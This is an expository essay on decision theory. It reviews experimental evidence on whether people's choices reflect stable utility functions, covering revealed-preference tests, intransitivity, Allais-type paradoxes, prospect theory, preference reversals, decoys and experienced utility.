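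How much we learn from a pass depends on how often random choosers would pass. Suppose a true utility maximiser always passes. If random choosers pass 1% of the time, a pass multiplies the odds that the shopper is maximising rather than choosing at random by 100. If they pass 99.96% of the time, as in Crawford and Tian's simulation with 24 goods and ten purchases, a pass changes those odds by almost nothing. A failure would still count against the shopper being a maximiser, but even random choosers would hardly ever fail.

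Real purchases can be just as uninformative as random ones, even though people buy a lot of a few things, which might produce more contradictions than the theorem suggests. Seror (2026), in *Measuring Hidden Consumer Heterogeneity with Revealed Preferences*, sampled the purchases of 480 American households across 379 categories of food and pooled them in pairs, as if two households were one shopper. On average, the pooled purchases passed GARP 99% of the time. When Seror instead sorted all the households into groups whose combined purchases had to pass, a typical pair ended up in the same group only 37% of the time. Since the pooled purchases of two separate households nearly always pass, a pass by one person is hardly evidence of a stable ranking.

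The experiments with two accounts are much more demanding. When Chen and colleagues simulated people choosing at random in their 22 rounds, only 1.5% scored above 0.9. The high scores of real participants therefore show that most people respond to exchange rates in a fairly orderly way during a session of a few dozen choices.

Outside the laboratory, economists can make the test harder to pass by putting goods into groups and assuming that what a person buys within one group doesn't depend on what they buy in the others. With 24 goods and ten purchases, the share of behaviour that passes falls from 99.96% to at most 73% with three groups of eight, and to at most 7% with six groups of four. Chen and colleagues relied on this kind of assumption when they looked only at meat and vegetables. But a shopper may then fail the test because the assumption is wrong. She may buy less meat in a month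 when fish is cheap, and an economist who has left out fish could mistake this for inconsistency.

### Tversky's circles

We can avoid many of these problems by offering people the same few options in pairs, again and again. Amos Tversky did this in 1969 with gambles he had designed to produce circular choices. Each of the five gambles offered a chance of winning a prize and otherwise nothing, and the better the chance, the smaller the prize. Here are three of them, with the prizes that a later replication converted to 2007 dollars:

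| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7 in 24 | $28.00 |
| C | 9 in 24 | $25.20 |
| E | 11 in 24 | $22.40 |

Suppose someone takes the larger prize when the chances of winning differ by no more than 2 in 24, and the better chance when they differ by more. They will choose A over C and C over E, because the chances in each pair are close. But the chances for A and E differ by 4 in 24, so they will choose E over A, which makes their choices circular even though they follow a clear rule.

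Tversky first gave 18 students a short test and kept the eight who leaned towards the larger prize when the gambles were close and the better chance when they were far apart. Over five weekly sessions, these eight chose between every pair of gambles 20 times. They often chose differently when the same pair came up again, so Tversky counted a student as preferring one gamble to another if they chose it more than half the time. By this measure, he reported statistically significant circular preferences in five of the eight.

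Hundreds of later papers cited the result, and many treated it as proof that people violate transitivity. Far fewer mentioned that Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne found an error in its statistical analysis in 1985. Their corrected test found a significant violation in only one of the eight students.

### Rankings that change

A more basic objection is that a person's majority choices can be circular even if no single choice comes from a circular preference. In 2011, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober illustrated this in *Transitivity of Preferences* with a student called Jim, who meets his adviser three times a week and offers her a choice of two places each time. Jim begins to doubt her rationality because she picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two thirds of the time.

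She explains that she always picks the place nearer to where she has just taught. On Mondays she teaches next to the alumni centre, and the library is second closest. On Wednesdays she teaches next to the library, and the coffee shop is second closest. On Fridays she teaches next to the coffee shop, and the alumni centre is second closest. Each day she has an ordinary ranking, and the circle appears only when Jim combines her choices from different days. Her daily rankings are like those of the committee members whose votes over desserts formed a circle, except that she uses only one ranking each day.

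What Regenwetter and colleagues call a mixture model assumes that every choice comes from a ranking, but that the ranking can change from one occasion to the next. The probability of choosing A over B is then the total probability of all the rankings that put A above B.

A model this flexible might seem able to fit anything, but it can fail. On any occasion when the adviser ranks A above B and B above C, she must also rank A above C. She can therefore rank C above A only on occasions when she ranks B above A or C above B. This gives a limit, known as a triangle inequality:

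P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1.

For Jim's adviser, the left-hand side is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3, which is exactly 1. Another student, Bob, has an adviser who chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time, and A over C 70% of the time. Bob's adviser looks far more rational than Jim's because his majority choices form the ranking A, B, C. But 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 is 1.1, so no mixture of rankings can produce his choices. In such a mixture, B could rank above A at most 10% of the time, and C above B at most 10% of the time. C can rank above A only when at least one of these happens, so he should choose C over A at most 20% of the time, but he does so 30% of the time.

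The inequality has to hold however we label the options, so a mixture can't produce a strong circle. If someone chose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 70% of the time, the sum would be 0.7 + 0.7 − 0.3 = 1.1, which again violates the inequality.

Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to Tversky's eight students. Six students' choice percentages broke at least one inequality, but the researchers concluded that the violation was too large to be due to chance for only one of them. They then repeated the experiment with 18 students they hadn't selected in advance, using an updated version of Tversky's gambles, a second set with equal average winnings, and a third set with prizes such as films and coffee. They found two significant violations in 54 tests, both by the same person.

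Yu, Dana and Kable (2022), in *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, used the same method for choices between artworks, chocolate bars and gambles. All but a few of their 129 tests were consistent with transitive preferences, including every test of the patients with ventromedial frontal damage. They note that with five options, only 5% of the possible combinations of choice percentages satisfy all the inequalities. The test looks very demanding compared with GARP for a basket of 20 goods.

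The 5% figure makes the test seem harder to pass than it is, though, because random choosers don't produce every combination of percentages equally often. Someone who tosses a coin for every choice will pick each option in a pair about half the time, and they pass easily because 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 is well below 1. Someone whose preferences were circular every day would also pass if the circle reversed direction each day, since each option would again win half the time.

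This is plausible. One of Regenwetter and colleagues' participants fitted the mixture model perfectly on the gambles with equal average winnings. But when the researchers checked every set of three gambles within each of the 20 rounds, the participant's choices were circular in 49 of the 200 sets. Someone tossing a coin would produce about 50 circles, because two of the eight possible patterns of three pairwise choices are circular. We can't tell from the percentages whether this person's rankings changed constantly or whether they had no preference and picked whatever caught their eye.

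Regenwetter and colleagues would reply that they were never trying to prove that everyone has firm preferences. They hold that anyone who claims people are intransitive needs evidence beyond reasonable doubt, and that the experiments hadn't supplied it. Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, think such evidence exists for some people. They reanalysed Tversky's data and four replications, comparing transitive models with models in which people weigh the difference in prizes against the difference in chances of winning. A model that allowed circular majorities fitted best for two thirds of the participants for whom they could make a prediction.

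A circular majority doesn't refute the mixture model, as Jim's adviser showed. But Ranyard and colleagues also review studies that tested the triangle inequalities with Bayes factors, which measure how much better one model predicts the data than another. These studies found strong evidence against the inequalities for about a quarter of the participants across the four replications, and for three of the eight students in Tversky's own data.

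The two sides can disagree about the same choices because they use different statistical tests. A significance test rejects the mixture model only if the choices would be very surprising if the model were true. A Bayes factor can favour circular preferences even when the choices are only mildly surprising on the mixture model, if circular preferences predict them much better. I think it likely that a minority of people do choose in circles among gambles designed to produce such choices, and that most other choices among a few options are compatible with rankings that change.

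But even if the mixture model were right about everyone, each person would switch between several utility functions rather than have one, and we usually couldn't work out which ones. If Maya is offered three desserts two at a time and picks each one half the time in every pair, she might be switching among all six possible rankings, or just between one ranking and its exact reverse. With five options, there are 120 possible rankings, and we have only ten percentages, one for each pair, to infer how often she uses each ranking.

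Jim's adviser is easier to understand because we know why her ranking changes. If the description of each option includes the room she has just left, a single function that gives shorter walks higher numbers fits her choices for the whole week. The same could be true of a shopper who wants more vegetables in spring. Adding context to the options in this way is much harder to defend if someone's choices change because a researcher reworded the same question.

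## Experiments with gambles, reworded questions and changed menus

Experiments with fruit budgets can test whether some utility function fits a person's purchases, while gambles let experimenters try to measure the function itself. In 1951 the statistician Frederick Mosteller and his colleague Philip Nogee tried this with a small group of Harvard students and members of the Massachusetts National Guard. Participants could stake five cents on beating a given hand at poker dice. Mosteller and Nogee varied the prize to find the amount at which each person took the bet half the time.

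Suppose not betting has utility 0 and losing five cents has utility −1. If Ravi has a one in three chance of winning and takes the bet half the time when the prize is 12 cents, then

⅓ × u(12 cents) + ⅔ × (−1) = 0,

so 12 cents has utility 2. If his utility rose in proportion to money, 10 cents would have been enough. Hands with other odds give other points on his curve. The students' curves mostly flattened as the prizes grew, while the guardsmen's tended to steepen. The curves also predicted choices among more complicated bets moderately well.

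A person with a fixed utility function should refuse the bet whenever the prize is below some amount and accept it whenever the prize is higher. But participants in Mosteller and Nogee's experiment accepted gradually more often as the prize rose. The researchers took the prize at which a person accepted half the time as that person's indifference point, and treated the gradual change around it as inconsistency. Economists still disagree about how much of people's behavior with gambles they can treat as inconsistency.

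### The Allais problem

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais published two choices that together cause trouble for any expected utility function. We can describe them as draws from 100 numbered tickets, with prizes in dollars:

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |
| B | nothing | 5 million | 1 million |
| C | 1 million | 1 million | nothing |
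| D | nothing | 5 million | nothing |

Many people choose A over B, because they don't want to risk losing a certain million, and D over C, because a 10% chance feels much like an 11% chance. Let the utility of nothing be 0. Choosing A over B then means

u(1m) > 0.10 u(5m) + 0.89 u(1m), or 0.11 u(1m) > 0.10 u(5m).

Choosing D over C means 0.10 u(5m) > 0.11 u(1m), which is the reverse, so no numbers for the prizes fit both choices.

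Savage, whose theorem derives probabilities and utilities from preferences, made these choices himself when he first saw the problem. He then laid the prizes out by ticket and noticed that tickets 12 to 100 give the same prize in A as in B, and the same prize in C as in D. On tickets 1 to 11, A is identical to C and B to D. He decided his first answer was a mistake and changed it.

Kahneman and Tversky popularised a simpler version, the common ratio effect. In their experiment, 80% of people preferred 3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of 4,000, but 65% preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. The second pair offers the same prizes as the first, with each chance of winning divided by four. Dividing both sides of an inequality by four can't reverse it, so an expected utility maximiser must choose the same prize in both pairs.

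These patterns are common but far from universal. *How Common is the Common-Ratio Effect?* (Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann, 2023) found the effect in 85 of 143 experimental designs and its reverse in 15. For Allais's own problem, his pattern appeared in 38 of 81 designs and its reverse in 16.

The choices break the independence axiom but still fit a ranking of whole gambles. If we give A, B, D and C the numbers 4, 3, 2 and 1, someone who chooses A over B and D over C picks the higher number each time.

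### How prospect theory changes the formula

Prospect theory replaces expected utility's sum of p × u(x) with the sum of w(p) × v(x). The function w turns probabilities into decision weights, which are too high for small probabilities and too low for large ones. The function v gives values to gains and losses relative to a reference point, usually what the person has now. It flattens as gains or losses grow, and it is steeper for losses than for gains.

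Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates for a typical participant imply that v(4,000) is 1.288 times v(3,000), and that chances of 80%, 25% and 20% have weights of 0.607, 0.291 and 0.261. If we set v(3,000) at 1, the 80% chance of 4,000 is worth 0.78, so the participant would prefer the certain 3,000. The 25% chance of 3,000 is worth 0.29 and the 20% chance of 4,000 is worth 0.34, so in this comparison the participant would prefer the riskier gamble.

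Allais's problem works in a similar way. On these estimates, raising a chance from 99% to 100% adds 0.088 to its weight, but raising it from 10% to 11% adds only 0.009. Someone with these weights can prefer both A and D, but only if they value five million less than about one and a half times as much as one million. The 1992 value function flattens much too slowly for that, so the same parameters don't explain every famous example.

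Prospect theory still has a value function for outcomes, but we have to measure it differently. Ravi was indifferent between a weekend in Wales and a gamble with a 0.7 chance of a fortnight in Japan and a cinema voucher otherwise. Expected utility theory gives Wales a utility of 0.7. Prospect theory, with the 1992 weights, gives it a value of only about 0.53, because it attributes the rest of his caution to how he weights probabilities. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Subjective Values in Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* that researchers use "subjective value" both for the value of an outcome and for the value of a whole gamble, which takes probabilities into account. Someone who follows prospect theory has both, so a failure of expected utility theory isn't evidence that the person has no values.

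The reference point is harder to reconcile with a single utility function, because the wording of a question can change it. In 1981 Tversky and Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people. One group chose between saving 200 for certain and a one in three chance of saving everybody, and 72% took the certain option. Another group chose between 400 people dying for certain and a one in three chance that nobody would die. The outcomes were the same as for the first group, but only 22% took the certain option.

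According to prospect theory, the shift occurred because the first group thought about gains and the second about losses. A utility function that depends only on the number of survivors can't reproduce both majorities. We could include the wording in the description of each option, but few people would say on reflection that they care about the wording itself.

### Preference or noise

Noise can produce part of the common ratio effect. An expected utility maximiser might value the same gamble differently each time she considers it. If a certain 3,000 has utility 1 for her and an 80% chance of 4,000 has expected utility 0.9, the difference is 0.1. Dividing both chances by four shrinks the difference to 0.025, but her fluctuations stay the same size. If they follow a bell curve and she chooses the safer gamble 80% of the time in the first pair, she will choose it only about 58% of the time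 in the second. An experimenter who compared the two percentages would see a common ratio effect, although the chooser's underlying preference never changed.

McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, tried to avoid this problem by asking people for amounts of money. In such a task, a person first states the certain sum she likes as much as an 80% chance of 4,000. She then states how large a prize must be for her to like a 25% chance of it as much as a 20% chance of 4,000. Expected utility theory requires the two amounts to be equal, and symmetric noise should not push either one systematically above the other. The researchers found no systematic common ratio preference among 900 participants. When the same people made ordinary choices, the common ratio effect could appear even in those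 whose valuations showed no such preference.

Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, reply that noise can distort valuations too. Suppose a woman's utility is the square root of the money she gets, and a gamble is worth 5 units of utility to her, so she should price it at 25 euros. If noise makes it feel like 4 or 6, she will say 16 or 36 euros, which average 26. When all the chances are a quarter as large, the same noise shifts the utility of the prize she names by 4 units instead of 1. That utility is now 1 or 9, so she says 1 or 81 euros, which average 41. She maximises expected utility, but her average answers suggest a common ratio preference. If the amount of noise differs between the two tasks, the averages could instead hide a real preference.

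They recommend going back to choices and asking only which gamble a person picks more than half the time. Fluctuations can bring our expected utility maximiser down from 80% to 58%, but not below 50%. By this stricter test, 41% of the 143 designs show the common ratio effect and 7% show the reverse. In the experiments from 2024 both figures are 10%, so the sceptics' own data still show no tendency in either direction. Echenique and Tserenjigmid attribute the difference partly to the choice of payoffs. In their simulation, someone who follows prospect theory showed the effect in only 383 of 3,645 versions of the problem.

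The stricter test is less reliable when it treats a whole group as one person. Suppose 100 people all maximise expected utility, and 70 truly prefer the certain 3,000 while 30 truly prefer the gamble. In the first pair, the 70 choose correctly, but 10 of the 30 choose the safer option by mistake. In the second, the 30 choose correctly, but half of the 70 choose the riskier option by mistake. So 80% choose the safer option in the first pair and 35% in the second, as in Kahneman and Tversky's experiment. But the 30 gamblers make more mistakes in the first pair, where the difference in utility is larger, whereas the noise explanation assumes that people make fewer mistakes when the difference is larger.

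Repeating the choices avoids this problem, because we can study one person at a time. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues, in *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, had 115 students in Zurich choose between 18 pairs of gambles 11 times each, and recorded how long every choice took. People tend to decide faster when one option is clearly better for them. Suppose we count a person's choices between two gambles, from fastest to slowest. If one gamble is never behind in the count, the person prefers it under a very wide range of assumptions about noise. If a few quick choices go the other way, we can't infer a preference. For example, one student picked the riskier gamble six times out of eleven, and those choices revealed no preference.

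It did reveal one in nearly 90% of cases. With a guaranteed prize on offer, 9% to 14% of the students preferred the riskier gamble. When the researchers scaled the chances down, 52% to 65% did. Two of the three pairs modelled on Allais's own problem showed a smaller shift in the same direction. This is good evidence that noise around expected utility doesn't explain everything, at least for students and for payoffs near the traditional ones. The students' answers were also noisy. In the main pairs, they gave the same answer all eleven times in only 42% of cases.

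The sceptics have since found departures from expected utility themselves. In *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) collected valuations from 2,102 people, using a much wider range of probabilities than earlier experiments. Near the values used in the classic experiments, they found both the common ratio effect and Allais's pattern. Over much of the rest of the range, they found a modest common ratio effect, the reverse of Allais's pattern, and a preference for mixtures of options. For example, someone might prefer $27 to a 90% chance of $35, but like best a lottery that usually pays $27 and otherwise gives them the gamble. No leading theory of risky choice, including prospect theory, predicts this combination of results.

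This combination was the most common, but it made up only 15% of observations, and the researchers estimate that about half the variation in people's valuations was noise. The apparent liking for mixtures may also partly reflect noise rather than preference. In an experiment designed to separate these explanations, Adeney's *Motivating Mixtures* found that noisy choice could account for about 75% of observations and a real taste for mixing for fewer than 15%.

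### Gambles without risk

A person might also turn down a good gamble because its value is hard to work out. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, tested this with sets of 100 boxes. In one task, 90 boxes contained $25 each and 10 were empty. The lottery version paid the contents of one randomly chosen box, while the "mirror" version paid the average of all 100 boxes, which was $22.50 for certain. Because the mirror involves no risk, a dislike of risk can't explain why someone would value it at less than $22.50.

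Participants nevertheless tended to undervalue mirrors with many full boxes and overvalue those with few. They did the reverse when the boxes contained losses. This pattern, which prospect theory attributes to probability weighting, was about as strong with mirrors as with lotteries. People who made larger errors with mirrors also valued lotteries further from their average payoff. Oprea concludes that much of what economists regard as attitudes to risk is error caused by complexity.

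Many participants may have misunderstood the mirrors. Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*, found that 75% made at least one error on questions about the instructions. Among the rest, the median participant valued mirrors at or near the amount the mirrors paid, but still valued lotteries much as prospect theory predicts. Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answers that the questions were meant to teach participants the rules, and that the average error in valuing mirrors is still significant among those who answered every question correctly. Both results can be correct. If about half of these participants price a mirror exactly and most of the others err in the same direction, the median error is zero but the mean error is not.

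A larger study supports the critics on the main point. Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable*, ran experiments with more than 4,000 people and checked whether they understood each task. When participants realised that a task involved no risk, the common ratio effect and caution over small stakes became much weaker. Both remained strong in real gambles. Bernheim and colleagues didn't test every pattern that Oprea did, but complexity alone is now an unlikely explanation of these two patterns.

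### How far choices are from expected utility

Famous problems can make a theory look worse than it is, because their inventors chose them to break it. In *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization*, Echenique, Imai and Saito (2018) studied choices less targeted at the theory's weaknesses, using three large surveys, including the Dutch one. Participants divided money between two accounts that were equally likely to pay out. Only five of the 3,724 participants chose exactly as a risk-averse expected utility maximiser would.

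They measured the distance for everybody else by asking how badly a person would have to misread the prices for the choices to make sense. Suppose points cost twice as much in the first account as in the second, but Omar still puts slightly more of them in the first. An expected utility maximiser who dislikes risk would do this only if he thought the first account was no more expensive than the second, so Omar would have to be misreading the relative price by a factor of at least two. For the median Dutch participant, the largest misreading needed in 25 rounds was a factor of about 3.7. In the two American surveys it was 3.5 and 3.1.

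These are big errors, and people whose choices passed GARP perfectly varied as much on this measure as everyone else. A statistical test that allowed for large misreadings rejected expected utility for at most 30% of participants in the Dutch survey, and for at most 11% and 21% in the others. But the more misreading we allow, the less the theory predicts about people's choices.

In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Joshua Peterson and colleagues (2021) compared theories using people's choices between nearly 10,000 pairs of gambles. They trained neural networks to predict the choices, restricting each network to the form of a particular theory. Networks based on prospect theory predicted choices better than those based on expected utility theory. A network in which the value of one gamble could depend on the other did better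 still. Their best interpretable model switched between two utility functions and two ways of weighting probabilities, depending on the gambles offered.

The last result matters most for the as-if reading, because if a gamble's value depends on the gamble it is compared with, we can't give each gamble one number and expect people to choose the gamble with the higher number. More recent models have moved further from a fixed utility function. In *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (2025), Ori Plonsky and colleagues predicted choices more accurately than prospect theory by combining machine learning with a model that has neither a utility curve nor decision weights. That model assumes that people estimate a gamble's average payoff and also imagine a few possible results. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Marcel Binz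 and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on over ten million choices from 160 psychology experiments. It usually predicted the behaviour of new participants better than theories written for each task.

A model that predicts choices well without using utilities doesn't prove that people lack them, because a flexible model can reproduce the choices of a utility maximiser. But it does weaken the case for utility functions, which was stronger when they were the best available way to predict choices.

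### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic compared two ways of asking the same question. They used pairs of bets with similar average payoffs, one with a high chance of a small prize and the other with a low chance of a large one. A pair from a later experiment shows the idea:

| Bet | Chance of winning | Prize | Loss otherwise |
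|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 35 in 36 | $4.00 | $1.00 |
| Long shot | 11 in 36 | $16.00 | $1.50 |

People often choose the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, 127 of 173 participants did this in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. Suppose Ravi chooses the safe bet, prices it at $3.80, and prices the long shot at $6. If those prices reflect how much he values each bet, he should have chosen the long shot.

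The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding in 1979, at least as it applied to economics. They listed 13 possible explanations, including weak incentives, confusion, and the fact that the experimenters were psychologists, then designed experiments to rule out as many as they could. Among participants who chose the safe bet, 56% priced the long shot higher when playing for imaginary money, and 70% did so when playing for real money.

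Ravi's answers could mean that his preferences are circular, or that he doesn't use the same values for choosing and pricing. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman separated these explanations in 1990 by also offering people a sum of money between the two prices, such as $5. If Ravi would rather have $5 than the long shot, his price of $6 was too high, and we don't need circular preferences to explain the reversal. In their experiment, only about a tenth of reversals came from circular choices, while about two thirds came from overpricing the long shot alone. One explanation is that people asked to name a price start from the prize, which is also an amount of money, and don't adjust it far enough for the odds.

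This makes it harder to settle the common ratio dispute with valuations. As Alós-Ferrer and colleagues note, researchers have often found that valuations are biased compared with choices. The valuation studies compare one stated amount with another, so a bias shared by both amounts might cancel out, but this isn't guaranteed.

A third method can give yet another answer. In *The Common Ratio Effect in Choice, Pricing, and Happiness Tasks*, people chose between common ratio gambles, priced them, and rated how happy each would make them. The most common choices followed Allais's pattern, but the most common happiness ratings favoured the safer gamble throughout. Such a bias is worse for the measurable-quantity reading than random error would be, because more measurements won't remove it.

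### Decoys

Omar is looking for a flat. Flat X is 20 minutes from work and has 40 square metres, while flat Y is 40 minutes away and has 60. He leans towards X. The agent then shows him flat Z, which is 45 minutes away and has 55 square metres. Nobody should want Z, because Y is closer and larger. But seeing Z may make Y look better, and Omar may now prefer Y to X.

If each flat has one number, adding Z can't change which of X and Y has the higher one. Even the mixture model, in which a person's ranking changes from day to day, can't explain a decoy that makes Y more popular. On any day when Omar ranks Y first out of three flats, he would also choose it if only X and Y were available.

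The marketing researchers Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported effects of this kind in 1982 with products such as cars, restaurants and beers. Many later studies found them too, but in 2014 two teams reported many failed attempts to reproduce them. Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin found that decoys worked when tables of numbers described the options, but usually not when people saw pictures or tried the products. Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn found a reliable effect in only 11 of 91 attempts.

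Huber, Payne and Puto replied that a decoy works only if people notice that one option is worse than another and don't already have a strong preference between the main options. That is a reasonable defence, but it means decoys are mainly evidence about choices in which people have no firm ranking. If Omar strongly prefers short journeys, for example, flat Z won't change his mind.

The consequences for the encoded reading are different. Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, argues that a mind can represent values and choose by them even when its choices form no consistent pattern. Omar's brain could value all three flats on one scale, with Z's presence raising Y's value, and then pick the highest. Learning experiments also find that the value of an option depends on its alternatives, and some neurons adjust their firing to the range of values on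 offer.

### Preferences made on request

Slovic and others concluded from such findings that people often construct preferences when asked for them. On this view, Ravi builds his answer from whatever the question makes prominent, rather than looking up a stored value for the long shot. The prize is prominent if he has to name a price, and the odds are prominent if he has to choose.

Constructed preferences can still be orderly. In the social security number experiment, which Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec published in 2003, students whose last two digits were high bid up to three times as much as those whose digits were low. The arbitrary number affected the general level of the bids, but almost everyone still bid more for a better wine than for an ordinary one. Later experiments have found much weaker effects of arbitrary numbers, so the size of the original result is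 doubtful.

The idea would explain why people can pass GARP in a single session without having a ranking that they also use in other settings. Someone dividing money between accounts could make up a policy in the first few rounds and stick to it. Chen and colleagues' comparison with the supermarket fits this account, though the supermarket scores were too unreliable to provide much evidence.

People surely have some preferences before they are asked to choose, such as for $5 over $4 or for a favourite dish over one they hate. The evidence that people construct preferences as they choose is strongest when the options are unfamiliar or close in value, as gambles in experiments usually are.

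### Whether there is a true function underneath

Many economists accept these findings but regard the inconsistent choices as mistakes by people who do have a true utility function. Plott, who had tried to make preference reversals disappear, later proposed that people discover their underlying preferences through practice and feedback. In 1996 Grether and James Cox found that reversals became less common when people priced bets in repeated auctions. But Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden showed in 2003 that people's bids tend to move towards the last market price they saw. People in repeated auctions may therefore be learning what others will pay, and they can become more consistent without discovering what they want.

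Savage's change of mind about the Allais problem is more direct evidence. If most people made the same correction after thinking, we would have some reason to believe their first answers were slips. The results are mixed. In a 1974 study, Slovic and Tversky gave people written arguments on both sides, and most continued to choose against the independence axiom. In a 2022 study, Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck first asked people which axioms they wanted their choices to follow. When participants saw that they had broken a rule they endorsed, they were more likely to change their choices than to give up the rule. Perhaps people have an underlying commitment to consistency, or they may find a clearly stated rule persuasive and adopt it on the spot, which would be another case of construction.

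*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden, 2016) objects that the error theory assumes a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Economists try to remove the shell's effects and recover what the inner agent wants, but the paper argues that psychology gives us no reason to think such an agent exists. Attention, memory and comparison produce both the choices we call errors and the ones we call rational, and nobody has described a separate process that generates consistent preferences.

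Suppose Nadia takes cake when it is at the front of the counter and fruit when fruit is at the front. Imagining her with full information, unlimited attention and perfect self-control might not show us which she truly wants, because none of these includes a preference for cake or fruit. She might still find both appealing and take whichever she saw first.

The objection is persuasive for cases like Nadia's, but it doesn't show that people never make errors. If a person wants more money but accepts $20 instead of a mirror that pays $22.50 for certain, she has made an error, because anyone can check which amount is larger. Bernheim and colleagues similarly argue that we can often prove someone misunderstood the options, but that it is hard to imagine proving that a person who understood them perfectly should have wanted something else.

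They also tested whether researchers can identify errors well enough to remove them. One method discards choices that people made without understanding the facts, and it gave no evidence that the common ratio effect was an error. Another discards patterns that also appear in riskless tasks, where they are clearly mistakes, and under this method the effect counted as an error. A third discards choices in which people say they have little confidence, and under this method failing to show the effect counted as the error. But low confidence often meant only that people were nearly indifferent, or worried that the gamble would turn out badly. From the same people's choices, an economist using the second method would infer a utility function much closer to expected utility than one using the third.

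## Reports of pleasure and satisfaction

Economists who infer people's wants from their choices have to decide which choices are mistakes. Another approach is to ask people how they feel. On the measurable-quantity reading, the amount of pleasure Maya reports getting from each dessert should match the numbers inferred from her choices, and we can check whether it does.

In *Back to Bentham?*, Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) give two reasons why economists stopped asking about pleasure. Economists thought nobody could measure feelings, and that nobody needed to, because a rational person who wants pleasure will choose whatever brings the most of it. Kahneman and his co-authors reject both. They call the weight an outcome has in someone's choices its decision utility, and how good or bad the outcome feels its experienced utility.

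In one example, a man with severe amnesia owns two toasters, one of which gives him a painful shock when he takes out the toast. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he doesn't care which one he uses. The toasters have the same decision utility for him but very different experienced utilities.

### Adding up feelings over time

People feel pleasure and pain from moment to moment, but they choose between things that last, such as holidays and operations. To give a whole episode one number, we have to combine the feelings from each moment. Edgeworth thought the total was the area under his hedonimeter's curve, and Kahneman and colleagues worked out the assumptions needed to justify such a sum.

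We first need a zero, which is a moment that feels neither good nor bad. They compare it to the neutral point for temperature. If you put each hand in a different pail of warm water, one warmer than the other, both hands will eventually feel neither hot nor cold. They then make three main assumptions:

- Adding a neutral stretch to an episode doesn't change its total.
- Making any moment feel better never lowers the total.
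- Replacing part of an episode with something that has a higher total raises the total of the whole, whatever comes before or after.

Given some technical conditions, these hold if and only if we can rank episodes by

∫ v(u(t)) dt,

where u(t) is the feeling the person reports at time t, and v turns each report into a value, with v(0) = 0. We need v because the reports may be only ordinal. Suppose an hour of pain at level 8 is exactly as bad as two hours at level 5. Then level 8 must count twice as much as level 5, whatever the labels on the scale suggest. Duration does the job here that probability did in Ravi's gambles.

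Someone still has to judge that the two episodes are equally bad, because the moment-by-moment reports don't include that judgment. Kahneman and colleagues offer the sum as a standard for evaluating episodes, but they don't claim that people meet it.

The third assumption is the most doubtful. Whether Omar would enjoy a long walk more than a book this afternoon depends on whether he spent the morning playing tennis or sitting at a computer. Kahneman and colleagues answer that the walk will feel worse after tennis, so his reports during the walk already include the effect. *Back to Kahneman* (2024) argues that this is demanding, because the reports must capture everything relevant about each moment. It also argues that it may be hard to find episodes independent enough of one another to be added together.

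The sum also ignores order, so a life that starts badly and improves has the same total as one with the same moments in reverse. Mitrouchev (2023), in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, sees philosophical problems with assuming both that episodes are independent and that their order doesn't matter. Many people would prefer the improving life without necessarily thinking that any moment of it feels better.

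### The cold-water experiment

Some comparisons don't depend on the disputed assumption. The first two assumptions alone imply that extending a painful episode with more pain can't improve the total. *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) tested whether people choose accordingly.

Thirty-two male students held one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In another trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in the water for 30 more seconds while the experimenters gradually warmed the water to 15°C. Half the students did the longer trial first. During both trials, they turned a dial to show their discomfort on a scale from 0 to 14. They then chose which trial to repeat, and 22 of the 32 (69%) chose the longer one. In a second experiment without the dial, 24 of 37 chose the longer trial.

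The extra half minute still hurt, but for most students it hurt less than the first minute. Among the 21 whose discomfort fell by at least two points, average discomfort went from 8.5 after a minute to 4.4 at the end. Of those 21, 17 chose the longer trial, compared with only five of the other 11.

The researchers explain this with the peak-end rule, under which people judge a past episode by roughly the average of its worst moment and its last. For the 21 students, that average was about 8.5 for the short trial and 6.5 for the long one. An episode's length hardly affects the judgment, even when people remember it. Most of the students knew which trial had lasted longer, and one was overheard saying, "The choice I made doesn't seem to make much sense."

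Kahneman and colleagues describe the same effect in a hospital trial with 682 patients having a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible tube. For half of them, chosen at random, the doctor left the tube in place for about a minute after finishing. This was mildly uncomfortable, but those patients remembered the whole procedure as less unpleasant than the other patients did.

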